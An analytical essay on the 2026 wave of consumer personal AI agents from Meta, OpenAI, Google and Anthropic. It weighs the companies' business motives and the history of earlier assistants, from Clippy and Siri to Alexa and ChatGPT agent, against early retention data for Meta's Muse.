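These statements are all about usefulness. It is an inference that the labs also want to make it hard for users to leave, and leaving would be fairly easy. A user can reconnect a calendar to another agent in a minute or two, and the notes an agent keeps are mostly text, which is easy to copy. Anthropic even offers a tool for importing memories into Claude, since a company trying to win customers from a larger rival benefits from making it easy to switch. Leaving a social network is much harder, because a user's friends have to leave too. Google has the strongest hold on its users, but that comes from Gmail, which most of them would keep whichever agent they chose.

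### Earning subscriptions and a share of purchases

An agent that people trust to shop for them could remain free for the shopper and charge merchants only when it completes a purchase. A sale is worth more to a merchant than an ad view, because the person who sees an ad may not buy anything.

Meta has announced this plan. In July, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would charge for its agents through a mix of subscriptions and volume-based pricing, and would move towards charging businesses only when it achieved results for them. By October, Osmonbekov reports, the plan was for businesses to pay a fee when Muse helped complete a sale, while basic use stayed free for consumers. Zuckerberg said shopping was already the most common use of Muse and the average purchase was over $200. He also expects Muse to eventually bring in more money per user than Meta's existing apps. 字母榜 adds that Meta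 intends to start making money from Muse earlier than it did with past products.

Zuckerberg's August essay gave a different impression, promising free versions for billions of people and an auction that would let others buy extra computing power at the lowest possible price. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, found that the 6,542-word essay never used the word "advertising", although advertising pays for most of the computing power Zuckerberg was promising to share. The merchants' fee, at least, is a clear commercial reason to offer an agent for free.

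OpenAI and Anthropic rely on subscriptions, and neither has said it will take a share of the money spent through its agent. OpenAI added Dots to the Plus plan at no extra charge, so the agent earns money only if people subscribe, stay or move to a higher plan because of it. Duet shares an allowance with chat, which might also encourage upgrades. Anthropic has not given that as a reason for the design, and a shared allowance may simply be easier to run.

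### Keeping users from a rival

The defensive argument depends on many people wanting only one assistant. If a rival's agent already has access to their email and plans, they may start asking it questions they used to ask Claude or ChatGPT. A lab could then lose users to a rival with a better assistant, even if its own model is better. Shao makes this argument about Anthropic and suggests that Duet may be partly defensive, giving subscribers a way to hand off daily tasks without going to a competitor.

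Competition probably affected when Anthropic released Duet more than whether it built it. Muse, Dots and Duet all appeared within about six weeks, and Anthropic offered Duet first to people who already paid for Claude, the customers it had most reason to protect. But companies cannot build such products in six weeks, and Shao describes earlier steps Anthropic took in the same direction. In June it introduced Claude Tag, which follows discussions in the workplace messaging app Slack and checks back on unresolved tasks. In September it updated Claude to continue assignments after users closed their laptops.

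No lab has publicly said that it is building an agent because it fears a rival, so this is an inference. If it is right, a lab might keep an unprofitable agent going for years because its competitors have one, but if one lab gave up, the others would have less reason to continue.

### Learning from real use

Developers can test a coding agent on thousands of problems with known answers, but no comparable collection exists for a family's errands, and no laboratory test can show whether someone wants to hear about a $40 refund during dinner. A lab that releases early can find out which tasks people hand over, where the agent fails and when its messages annoy them, and then improve the product before a latecomer has any users to learn from.

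This is the best documented of the five motives, because Altman gave it as a reason for restricting Dots at first. Anthropic's choice of a research preview suggests the same motive. Zuckerberg explained in July why a consumer agent has more to learn than a coding agent. He said engineers are willing to spend time making an agent work, whereas a personal agent has to work "out of the box" and be easy enough for billions of people to use.

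OpenAI may have learned less than it hoped about those billions of people from its early users. People who pay at least $100 a month for ChatGPT are likely to be unusually keen on AI and patient with it. They can reveal many technical faults, but they probably reveal less about the habits of households that have never paid for software. Muse, which was mostly free from the start, should give Meta better information about ordinary users.

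### Four strategies compared

| Company | Audience it starts with | Who pays | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3.6 billion daily users of its apps | Merchants and heavy users | People trust Meta with their accounts and shop through Muse |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscribers | Subscribers | The agent keeps people subscribed, and running it becomes cheaper |
| Google | Users of Gmail, Docs and Gemini | Subscribers, except in the six countries where it is free | People notice the agent and use it inside familiar products |
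| Anthropic | Claude subscribers, many of them professionals | Subscribers, at a price not yet set for Duet | Duet saves enough working time to justify its cost |

Meta's fee on purchases brings in little from each sale, so Muse needs a great many shoppers, and charging them to use it would keep most of them away. Meta can reach them through WhatsApp, which Zuckerberg called the leading place where people use its existing assistant. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, regards access to Meta's other products as a huge advantage for Muse if users can overcome their privacy fears.

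OpenAI did the opposite and started with the people who pay most. That limited its costs while each dot needed a lot of computing power. It also gave Meta about 12 weeks to recruit ordinary users before Dots reached the $20 plan. OpenAI is now pursuing employers too. Ortiz reports that business customers can try Dots in their workspaces at no extra cost until 13 January, when OpenAI will turn them on by default.

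In theory, Google has the easiest task, because its users' mail, documents and calendars are already on its servers. Siegler thought Google was the company that should have built Muse, but judged in mid-October that Spark was "just not breaking through in the same way". Google renamed Spark and made it free in six countries a month later, so that judgment may be out of date. It still points to a weakness of bundling, since people can easily overlook a new button in an app they have used for years.

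Anthropic is aiming at fewer people with more to gain. Shao reports that in April it had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year. Duet offers individual subscribers some of the same administrative help. Anthropic doesn't need billions of users if Duet saves someone like a café owner an afternoon a week.

### Is the real demand for help at work?

Anthropic's choice reflects a view between those of the optimists and the sceptics, that personal agents will last, but mainly as help with work. The labs' demonstrations lend this view some support. The examples on Anthropic's product page are all work tasks for an imaginary customer who runs a growing café business. Duet has booked interviews with three finalists for a job, summarised a client's changes to a $410,000 contract and drafted refunds for 27 wrong deliveries. It has also filled in a health permit form,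 and will pay the $640 fee through Link once the owner approves.

Altman's launch examples also included debugging computer systems and writing code. In the conference programme, OpenAI promised a session in which a persistent personal agent would help investigate a computer outage at two in the morning. OpenAI would have shown work examples to an audience of developers in any case, so these are weaker evidence than Anthropic's page. Zuckerberg's observation that agents first took off in coding is more telling, because he was arguing for a household product.

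The economics also favour using agents for work rather than at home. Suppose an agent saves someone 20 minutes a week, or about 87 minutes a month. If that person bills clients at $60 an hour, the time is worth $87, more than four times the price of a $20 subscription. Time saved at home may be just as welcome, but it doesn't bring in money to pay for the agent. Office work also consists largely of messages, forms and documents, which an agent can handle. At home, an agent can help with shopping but can't do physical chores such as laundry.

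The main counterevidence is that people use Muse mostly for shopping. Zuckerberg also expected, in Meta's earlier letter *Personal Superintelligence*, that people would spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. If he is right, an agent built around office administration will serve a shrinking part of people's day.

For many people the two markets are hard to separate. A self-employed plumber has invoices and dentist's appointments in the same inbox and would want one agent to deal with both. The work view is most convincing as a prediction about who will pay for a subscription, and less so for an agent that is free to use and earns money from purchases, because that income depends only on people shopping.

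### Why this time could be different

Earlier assistants promised similar help but disappointed. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) calls the Siri that Apple bought in 2010 "disappointingly moronic", but suggests that the era of personal agents "may at last have arrived".

The main reason to think personal agents will last is that language models can handle requests their developers never foresaw. Earlier assistants had to match each command to a prepared function, so programmers had to add support for every new kind of errand. The assistants refused so many requests that users learned a few commands that worked and stopped trying others. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that an agent with a language model could, in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out a suitable reply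 and send it. Users no longer have to know which commands work. The drawback is that an assistant that attempts any request can also make mistakes on any of them.

People also already know how to use messaging apps, which Siegler expects will help persuade them to try an agent, especially after years of typing to ChatGPT. Messaging suits slow errands better than speech because a voice assistant needs its user in the room and paying attention, whereas an agent can ask for approval by message at noon and get the answer at three.

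Siegler puts most weight on proactive help. An assistant that can supposedly do anything presents its user with an empty box, and the user has to think of a task. Siegler calls this a "blank page meets boil the ocean" problem. An agent that opens with "your television is now $300 cheaper" removes the need to think of one. Ortiz had been one of the biggest sceptics and had rarely found a helpful use for an agent. She set up Dots on a whim and, without entering anything else, began to receive observations that "honestly amazed" her. This is one technology reporter's account of a new product, but it describes the feature that earlier assistants most lacked.

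The labs can also improve an agent by replacing its model, without the user having to learn anything new. Siegler was impressed that Muse worked so well before Meta had a true frontier model. Meta has since released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model in a statement quoted in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

These are good reasons to expect that people will try an agent and that it will work better than Siri did. Siegler separates this from the question of whether people will keep using it, which he thinks they will do only if it stays useful, for example by saving them money.

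### A reason to build is not a reason to use

Critics of the labs' case reply that a company's motive for building something is not evidence that anyone wants it. Meta would like a share of everyone's shopping, and OpenAI would like ChatGPT to be the first place people turn, but people may not want to shop through an agent and may be happy with the services they use now. Daly, who does not oppose AI and helps companies build memory systems for agents, calls Zuckerberg's essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future in the essay as "primarily good for Meta". Ortutay ended her launch report by asking whether people would use Muse.

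The reply is correct but incomplete. Most of the strategic benefits come only after people adopt the product. An agent can't lock in users who abandon it in the first week, or earn fees if nobody shops with it. A large company also can't create a habit just by promoting a product. Siegler notes that Sora, OpenAI's video app, stayed at the top of Apple's App Store for only a few days even though OpenAI promoted it through ChatGPT, while Muse was still there after a month. That comparison favours Muse, but an app's rank mostly reflects new downloads, not continued use.

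Whether agents last still depends partly on the labs' motives, because these affect how long the labs will keep trying. A company that expects agents to take over from search engines and shopping sites can pay for several poor versions and has a strong reason to fix what drove people away. A start-up with the same product might run out of money first. Strong motives therefore make it more likely that a good agent will eventually exist, if one is possible, but they aren't evidence that people want the present ones.

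The same motives make demand harder to measure. Free access, a prominent button and a setting that is on by default all increase the number of people who use an agent, including many who would not miss it. Purchases through Muse are better evidence because people are spending their own money, although they might have bought the same things elsewhere. People's willingness to pay for an agent once they are used to it would be more revealing. Duet's first users will have to decide whether to pay when Anthropic sets a price.

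## The case that they will disappoint: the record of earlier assistants

Technology companies have been promising a general assistant since the 1980s, and each assistant so far has done much less than its makers said it would. This record gives sceptics a simpler reason for doubt than the labs' motives do.

Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, made this argument a week before Muse came out. Siegler writes that an assistant that takes over people's tedious chores is always about to arrive, but "that day never comes". Companies can make the product work in a demonstration or two, but in ordinary use it breaks "at basically every other seam", whatever the underlying technology. Forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 2016 Scientific American's *Open AI Ecosystem Portends a Personal Assistant for Everyone* predicted that most people could soon afford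 an assistant for the price of a few lattes a month, "maybe even this year". In *Hello, Computer*, Siegler admits to having written for almost two decades that voice computing was "right around the corner".

In the September column, Siegler allows that the technology may be right this time, with heavy stress on "may". The strength of the argument depends on why the earlier products failed and whether those causes still apply.

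### From a concept film to Clippy

The best-known version of the idea is Apple's 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator*. *Secrets of Siri*, Weber's history for the Computer History Museum, describes the film's professor planning the day on a touch-screen tablet while an assistant in a bow tie finds a colleague by video and fends off calls from the professor's mother. Apple had no such software. It soon set the assistant aside and worked on the tablet, which became the Newton.

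Some of the people at Apple who still wanted to build the assistant left in 1990 to form General Magic. They planned small software agents that would order lunch or find the best airline fare, but the handheld devices meant to run them were slow, heavy, expensive and years late. The company tried again in 1998 with Portico, a voice-controlled assistant that read out email over the phone. General Magic shut Portico down and filed for bankruptcy within four years, according to HuffPost's 2013 history of Siri.

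Microsoft's Bob (1995) covered the Windows desktop with a cartoon house whose animated residents gave advice. It sold badly, and Microsoft dropped it within about a year. Clippy, the animated paperclip added to Office in 1997, reached far more people because it came with the software. It looked for simple patterns, such as "Dear" at the top of a page, and offered help writing a letter, which most users already knew how to do. Horvitz's group at Microsoft had built a prototype that estimated how likely a user was to want help, but the company used cruder rules to decide when Clippy should interrupt. Microsoft switched Clippy off by default in 2001 and removed it in 2007.

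### Siri did more before Apple bought it

The US Defense Department spent $150 million on the research project that Siri grew out of. A 24-person start-up released Siri as an iPhone app in early 2010. HuffPost reports that the app drew on 42 web services and could buy tickets, reserve a table or call a taxi without the user opening anything else. MIT Technology Review's *Apple Expected to Acquire Siri* (2010) found in its own tests that the app lived up to the hype.

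Apple bought the company about two months after the launch and made Siri part of the iPhone in October 2011. Apple added speech, more languages and links to about a dozen of its own tools, but disconnected most of the outside services. Siri couldn't book a restaurant again until 2012. Industry insiders told HuffPost that a start-up could make deals with dozens of services fairly easily, while any agreement with Apple involved many lawyers and meetings. Apple also had to adapt Siri to dozens of languages.

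Apple's presentation of Siri made its remaining gaps more annoying. The original app showed sample questions each time someone used it, but Apple mostly left people to guess what they could ask, under the slogan "Your wish is its command". In a test by the investment bank Piper Jaffray in December 2012, Siri understood 91% of queries but answered only 77% correctly.

Norman Winarsky, one of Siri's founders, wanted it to start with travel and entertainment, learn those thoroughly and then expand. In *A Siri creator is surprised by how much Siri still can't do*, Purtill reports that seven years after Apple launched it, Siri was still the most popular assistant, but its use was declining and it was good mainly for reminders, weather and text messages. Hackaday (2023) described someone trying to book a hotel abroad who needed more than ten attempts just to get Siri to phone one.

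Microsoft's Cortana had a similar history. Microsoft launched it in 2014 as a proactive assistant that would track flights and remind people of promises they had made in email. It had about 140 million monthly users in 2017, partly because it was in the Windows taskbar. But Microsoft's phones had failed by then, which left Cortana on desktop computers, where people had less use for a voice assistant. Microsoft shut down the Windows app in 2023.

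Siri's history only partly supports Siegler's view that such products ultimately fail because the technology isn't good enough. The 2010 app could do things that Apple's version couldn't, so some of the decline came from business decisions. But the app worked in only one language and was available for only a couple of months before Apple bought it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked for a hundred million users.

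### Facebook M and Google Duplex relied on people

Facebook, now Meta, began testing an assistant called M inside Messenger in August 2015. AppleInsider's *Facebook launches 'M' virtual assistant driven by both human and artificial intelligence* reported that M would recommend holidays, restaurants and presents and make the booking or purchase. It could also wait on hold with a cable company.

M's software drafted each reply, and a contractor either sent it or wrote a better one. The contractors' choices were supposed to teach the software to work alone, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. But people handled more than 70% of requests. M was often impressive. Fortune (2015) reported that it helped a journalist book and pay for a flight and add the dates to a calendar, although it couldn't call an Uber.

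Facebook greatly overestimated how fast its assistant, M, would learn. Its researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help. They later raised the estimate to many millions, according to The Information's *Behind Facebook’s Messenger Missteps*. M never got beyond a test group in California, which Quartz put at about 2,000 people and other accounts at 10,000.

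M was free to use, and the cost of contractors helps explain why Facebook didn't offer it to everyone. Suppose a contractor cost $18 an hour and spent five minutes on each request. Someone who made two requests a day would cost Facebook $90 a month.

Facebook closed M in January 2018 and kept only "M suggestions", an automated feature that offered stickers, polls and prompts during conversations. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) describes a tester who was discussing a novel about corpses drained of blood when M suggested making dinner plans.

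Facebook's M is poor evidence that people don't want an assistant. BuzzFeed News called its debut "mind blowing", and it was Facebook's plan to replace the people behind it with software that failed. M was also a free trial with a few thousand users, so we can't tell from it how many other people wanted an assistant.

Google's Duplex had the same weakness on a smaller scale. At its developer conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" as it talked. The version released to the public later that year mainly booked restaurant tables. In 2019, Google told the New York Times that human callers started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in on about 15% of the rest. On those figures, software completed about 64% of the calls alone. Google closed a related tool for filling in web forms in 2022, but kept the telephone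 technology for jobs such as confirming shops' opening hours.

### Alexa had plenty of users and little revenue

Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 on the Echo, a speaker it generally sold at or below cost. It expected to make the money back when people shopped by voice. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024, found that customers mostly used Alexa to set alarms and check the weather. A former senior employee recalled the fear that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and built only "a smart timer".

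The Journal counted more than 500 million Alexa-enabled devices worldwide, and Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* put use in 2018 at roughly a billion interactions a week. But most of those interactions were simple requests for music or a weather report, and partnerships with companies such as Domino's and Uber didn't change that. A writer for Fortune (2022) reported using an Echo at home for music, timers and delivery updates, but never to order anything.

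Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That sum also covers Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells, some of which made money, though commentators often attribute all of it to Alexa. Internal accounting helped the losses continue. Amazon credited each device with an estimate of what its buyers later spent elsewhere at the company, and two teams could claim the same revenue. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both teams could count part of the subscription.

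Amazon answered that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but wouldn't say how often or how much they bought. That share would include anyone who had shopped with it only once.

Alexa has lasted more than a decade and hundreds of millions of people have it, so it has succeeded by the standards of most gadgets. But it did not become the assistant that Amazon wanted. Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) found that people still mostly used it to set timers 11 years after launch.

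### Language models did not rescue the first attempts to use them

All the products above came before ChatGPT or ran mainly on older technology. Two gadgets released in 2024 used language models from the start. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 badge with a $24 monthly subscription, was supposed to let people leave their phones in their pockets. Reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong. Humane reportedly shipped about 10,000, and by the summer of 2024 customers were returning more pins than they were buying. HP bought most of the company's technology for $116 million in February 2025, and Humane switched off the pins' online services ten days later.

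Rabbit promised that its $199 R1 would operate apps for its owner. At launch it connected to only four services, including Uber and Spotify. Rabbit sold about 100,000, but that September the press reported that around 5,000 people were using it daily. Both gadgets also had to compete with the phones their buyers already owned.

Apple's second attempt was more successful but took a long time. In June 2024 it showed a Siri that could find a relative's flight in old emails and messages and work out when to leave for the airport. It advertised the feature with that year's iPhones, then postponed it. Press reports at the time suggested the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Amazon had similar trouble with Alexa, and Fortune (2024) took both companies' difficulties as a sign of how hard it is to add generative AI to an assistant built on older technology.

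Apple released the overhauled Siri on 14 September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) calls it a huge upgrade, while *iOS 27 preview* (Smith, 2026) calls a test version "practical but plain". Siegler rates the new Siri above the old one but below Muse and Dots. The 27 months between the demonstration and the release count more against Apple's forecasting than against the idea of such an assistant.

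OpenAI's early agents are the closest precedents for the products of 2026. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 to US subscribers paying $200 a month, used a web browser to make bookings, place orders and fill in forms. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, its model completed 38% of the tasks, while people complete about 72%. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent that July and made it available on much cheaper plans.

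The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* reports that ChatGPT agent reached four million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. Four million was about 11% of paying users at the time, but 0.6% of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

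A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some people didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. OpenAI turned to narrower tools, such as one for researching purchases, because people could tell what each one was for.

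OpenAI's later agents did much better. OpenAI estimates that Codex and ChatGPT Work, which operates across a person's apps and files, had about 10 million weekly users combined in July 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that more than a million people were using Codex for work outside software. These figures are good evidence that people will return to an agent when they have a specific job for it, though most of these users were programmers and other professionals.

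### Why they failed, and what has changed

Five causes account for most of these disappointments, and most products suffered from several at once.

| Cause | Products it hurt most | What capable language models change |
|---|---|---|
| The software could not handle open requests | Facebook M, Siri, Alexa | They remove most of the problem |
| Each task needed its own integration | Siri, Rabbit R1 | They reduce it, but businesses can refuse access |
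| Users did not know what to ask for | ChatGPT agent, Siri | They do little on their own |
| Errors cost more than the time saved | Clippy, AI Pin, Apple's 2024 Siri | They reduce it, more for some tasks than others |
| Use brought in too little revenue | Alexa | They do not remove it, and they add running costs |

The case that this time is different is strongest for open-ended requests. Boris Katz, a pioneer of the field, argued in MIT Technology Review's *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed* (2019) that machine learning would not solve the problem of "real understanding". Whether or not current models understand, they can interpret almost any errand that a person can describe. MacDailyNews' *Personal assistant bots like Apple’s Siri have a serious problem* (2016) reports Charles Jolley's argument that an assistant built from separate skills had no good way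 to choose between them when several could do the same job. A modern agent makes that choice by reading descriptions of its tools.

Older assistants also forgot their users. Justine Cassell, who studies conversation between people and computers, complained to Science Friday that Siri, Cortana, M and Alexa all talked as if they had just met the user. Cassell wanted an assistant that would mention that something you looked at online last week was now cheaper. OpenAI now advertises Dots with almost the same example.

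Integration has become easier because an agent can use a website without an agreement with its owner, whereas Siri's founders needed a connection to each of those 42 services. Weber still regards combining many services into one smooth process as the central unsolved problem, and thinks generative AI has only begun to address it. For example, a model may find an excellent restaurant but fail to check how long the food takes to arrive. Website owners can also block agents, and Siegler notes that Amazon already blocks those of other companies.

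ChatGPT agent is the best evidence that giving people a language model doesn't show them what to ask for. It could attempt a huge range of tasks, but most people who tried it stopped using it. Proactive suggestions may solve this, but they bring back Clippy's problem of interrupting people. An agent with access to a year of someone's email can make far better suggestions than Clippy, which reacted to the word "Dear", and it can also interrupt about far more things.

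The effect of errors is easiest to see with a little arithmetic. Suppose a successful task saves t minutes, a failed one costs f extra minutes to put right, and the user spends c minutes checking the result in either case. Using the assistant saves time on average only when its probability of success is higher than

p* = (f + c) / (t + f).

If using an assistant to book a hotel saves 10 minutes when it works, needs 2 minutes of checking and loses 30 minutes when it goes wrong, the assistant must succeed more than 80% of the time to save any time overall. At a success rate of two-thirds, the lower end of the range reported for Apple's postponed Siri, the user would lose more than five minutes per booking. Setting a kitchen timer by voice saves about 10 seconds, needs no checking and takes 10 seconds to correct, so even an assistant that is right 60% of the time saves time on average.

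This may explain much of how people used Alexa. They kept using it for tasks where mistakes did little harm and gave up on the rest, though they may still have wanted help with hotels. Better models move more tasks above the threshold, starting with those that are easy to check. Tasks such as booking a wedding venue, where f is enormous, will cross it last.

Even a popular assistant can lose money. Amazon's experience should worry Meta in particular, since both companies expected shopping to pay for a cheap or free assistant. But Meta's plan to charge merchants for completed sales also has an older precedent. The original Siri company took a commission on purchases made through its app, HuffPost reports, though Apple dropped that plan before anyone could see whether it worked on a large scale.

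### How much past failure can prove

Lists of failed assistants leave out some successes because people no longer call them assistants. In 2013 HuffPost said the next advance in the field was software that told people to leave early for a meeting because of traffic. Phones now do this routinely, and hardly anyone thinks of it as having an assistant. Spam filters and automatic calendar entries for flights also took over small secretarial jobs. Siegler's list includes none of these small successes because it is a history of grand promises.

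*Knowledge Navigator* shows why repeated failure can be a poor guide to whether a product will eventually succeed. Besides the assistant, the film showed a tablet and video calls. Apple launched the Newton in 1993 and cancelled it in 1998, and Microsoft's tablet computers of the early 2000s remained a niche product. Then Apple sold about 15 million iPads in 2010. AT&T demonstrated its Picturephone in 1964 and began selling the service in 1970, but signed up only a few hundred customers and gave up. Video calls became ordinary decades later, after cheap cameras and fast connections had spread for other reasons. The early versions failed because they lacked parts that later became common, and counting the failures in 1975 or 2005 would not have shown when those parts would arrive.

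But anyone who cites tablets and video calls has also chosen the examples after seeing the results. Household robots have disappointed for just as long and still do. Amazon spent more than $1 billion developing Astro, a robot meant to act as a kind of butler, and in 2024 was still selling it by invitation only, for $1,600. Nobody could have predicted just from the number of earlier attempts that tablets would succeed while household robots kept disappointing.

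A crude estimate of the next assistant's chance of success depends heavily on which earlier assistants count as failures. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for short records, puts the chance of success at (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s successes in n similar attempts. If Bob, Clippy, Siri, Cortana, M, Alexa, Duplex, the AI Pin, the R1 and ChatGPT agent count as ten failures, the next assistant has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%. If Siri and Alexa count as successes because so many people kept using them, the chance rises to 25%.

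The ten attempts were not independent either. Siri, Cortana and Alexa used similar technology and ran into similar limits. Grouping the ten into four kinds (desktop helpers, voice assistants, services that relied on human staff, and early products built on language models) gives a chance of 1 in 6, or about 17%, if all four failed. The category's chances are also better than any one product's. If each of the four lab agents had an independent 8% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one would last would be about 29%. Because the agents share many strengths and weaknesses, the chance would be lower than that if each still had an 8% chance, but it would be above 8%.

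None of these numbers is a serious forecast, because Laplace's rule assumes that the new attempt resembles the old ones, which is what the two sides dispute. A fair base rate would need a list of every consumer assistant above some size, chosen without regard to how each turned out. It would also need the same observation period for each product and a single definition of success, such as the share of new users who still delegate multi-step tasks a year later. Companies have rarely published such figures. They prefer to announce devices sold or monthly users, which can be high even for a product that has little lasting effect, as Cortana did with 140 million users.

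Without that information, it makes more sense to weight the precedents by how closely they resemble the new agents. Clippy and Bob should count for very little. M and the early Siri suggest that people liked an assistant that could finish an errand, while Alexa is a strong warning that an assistant can lose money. ChatGPT agent deserves the most weight, because it came from a major lab, ran on a capable language model and lost more than three-quarters of its paying weekly users within months. But it waited for instructions, and OpenAI allowed subscribers on its $20 plan only about 40 requests a month, too few for a daily habit. The 2026 agents work without being asked and run on much better models. If their users still leave at a similar rate, that will support the sceptics far more strongly than Clippy's history does.

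## Do people keep using them?

ChatGPT agent lost most of its paying weekly users within months, so one test for the agents of 2026 is whether people leave them as quickly. Muse is by far the best documented of these. In its first weeks, people returned to it more often than to the leading chatbots, and by early December its seven-day retention had risen by half. But nobody outside Meta's test groups had used it for three months by then, and Meta was advertising it heavily for at least part of that time.

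### What each figure counts

A download is one installation of an app, and a set-up is one user's creation of an agent. Weekly and daily users are all the people active in a given week or on a given day, including both new and existing users. Retention is the share of a group of new users who are still active a stated number of days later.

An app can report steady user numbers even if nobody comes back to it. Suppose 100 new people install an app each day for a week, and each opens it only once. The company can truthfully announce 700 downloads, 700 weekly users and a steady 100 daily users, although its retention is zero. The daily and weekly figures will hold steady for as long as the company pays for enough advertising to bring in 100 new people a day.

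Advertising inflates retention much less, and may lower it, because people who install an app after seeing an advertisement are often less interested than those who went looking for it. But seven-day retention can miss regular users, because it normally counts only people who are active on the seventh day itself. Someone who installs an agent on a Tuesday and uses it every Saturday to plan the week's meals counts as lost the following Tuesday. Some analysts count everyone who comes back on the seventh day or later, which gives a higher number, so it is safest to compare retention figures from the same firm.

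Active users are harder to count for personal agents than for most apps, because agents work while their owners are asleep. If an agent checks an inbox at three in the morning and finds nothing, a company could count its owner as active that day. But counting only people who type something would leave out someone who reads the agent's message every morning, finds it useful and has no reason to reply.

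### Muse's first six weeks

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal Meta data, shows the size of this effect. At the start of October, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way. The difference of roughly a million could include people who only read a message or approved a request and, depending on how Meta defines use, some whose agent kept running without them.

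Many of those weekly users may also have been very new. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, reported that only 23 apps had ever matched Muse's early uptake. If the 5 million downloads were spread evenly over the 23 days since launch, about 1.5 million came in the last week. Up to half of the 3 million people giving prompts could therefore have been using it for a week or less.

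Sensor Tower, which estimates app use from a sample of phones, published fuller figures later in the month. According to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done, most of them games. Sensor Tower's latest estimates were 10.2 million downloads in the United States and 10.9 million worldwide. It estimated Muse's US retention at 30% after seven days and 23% after 14 days, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Muse had about 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier.

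Five days later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. That is about 2.5 million people a day, which matches Sensor Tower's estimate.

The agreement is reassuring because Meta counts from its own records, which Sensor Tower can't access. It also suggests that background activity did not inflate Meta's daily figure much, since estimates like Sensor Tower's normally depend on someone opening the app. The match is probably less exact than it looks, because both figures are rounded and Sensor Tower would miss people who use Muse only on the website or in WhatsApp.

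The number of set-ups adds little information beyond the number of downloads. Meta reported 10 million set-ups in two countries, nearly as many as the 10.9 million downloads Sensor Tower reported worldwide, so either almost everyone who installed Muse created an agent or many people created one without the app.

### How many of the early users stayed?

Combining these estimates gives a rough idea of how many people stayed beyond two weeks, which none of them measures directly. Muse averaged about 260,000 downloads a day in its first month. The calculation assumes that this rate held until 16 October and that Sensor Tower's retention figures applied to everyone.

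All 260,000 people who installed Muse on 16 October would count as daily users that day, along with 73% of those who installed it one day earlier, 40% from three days earlier, 30% from seven days earlier and 23% from 14 days earlier. If we estimate the days in between, people who installed Muse within the previous two weeks would make up about 1.5 million of the 2.5 million daily users. The other million would have to come from the 6.2 million people who installed it before then, so about one in six of them was active on an ordinary day in mid-October.

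One in six would be a failure for a messaging app, but it may be a good result for an agent that runs errands, because few households have an errand worth delegating every day. The weekly share would also be higher. If daily use had been growing by 15% a week since the start of October, Muse had about 1.9 million daily users when The Information reported its 4 million weekly users. The average weekly user would then have been active a little over three days a week.

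By the same calculation, people in their first week made up nearly two-fifths of the 2.5 million daily users. If downloads had stopped in mid-October, daily use would have dropped sharply within days, even if Muse's established users were happy with it.

Zuckerberg also told investors that retention among the earliest adopters seemed to improve the longer they used Muse. This is true of most products, because the least interested people leave first. If half of an app's new users love it and the other half quit within a week, departures will fall to almost nothing in the second week even if nobody likes the app more than before. The improvement would be more encouraging if people who had been using Muse for a month also began to use it more often.

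### Advertising, and a slowdown in the United States

EconoTimes also reported Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October up to that point, up from 23% in September. Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among US brands by the number of times people saw its advertisements. These shares and rankings don't show how many dollars Meta spent or how many downloads the advertisements produced. But Meta stepped up its promotion in the same weeks that Muse passed 10 million downloads, and the promotion probably produced some of the 15% weekly growth in daily users.

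Hunterbrook, a news company with an affiliated investment fund, reported that Muse's growth was slowing, citing figures from the data firm TickerTrends. The fund was betting against Meta's shares, so it stood to profit if investors believed the report. The claim is therefore worth checking against other data, though Meta has just as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion.

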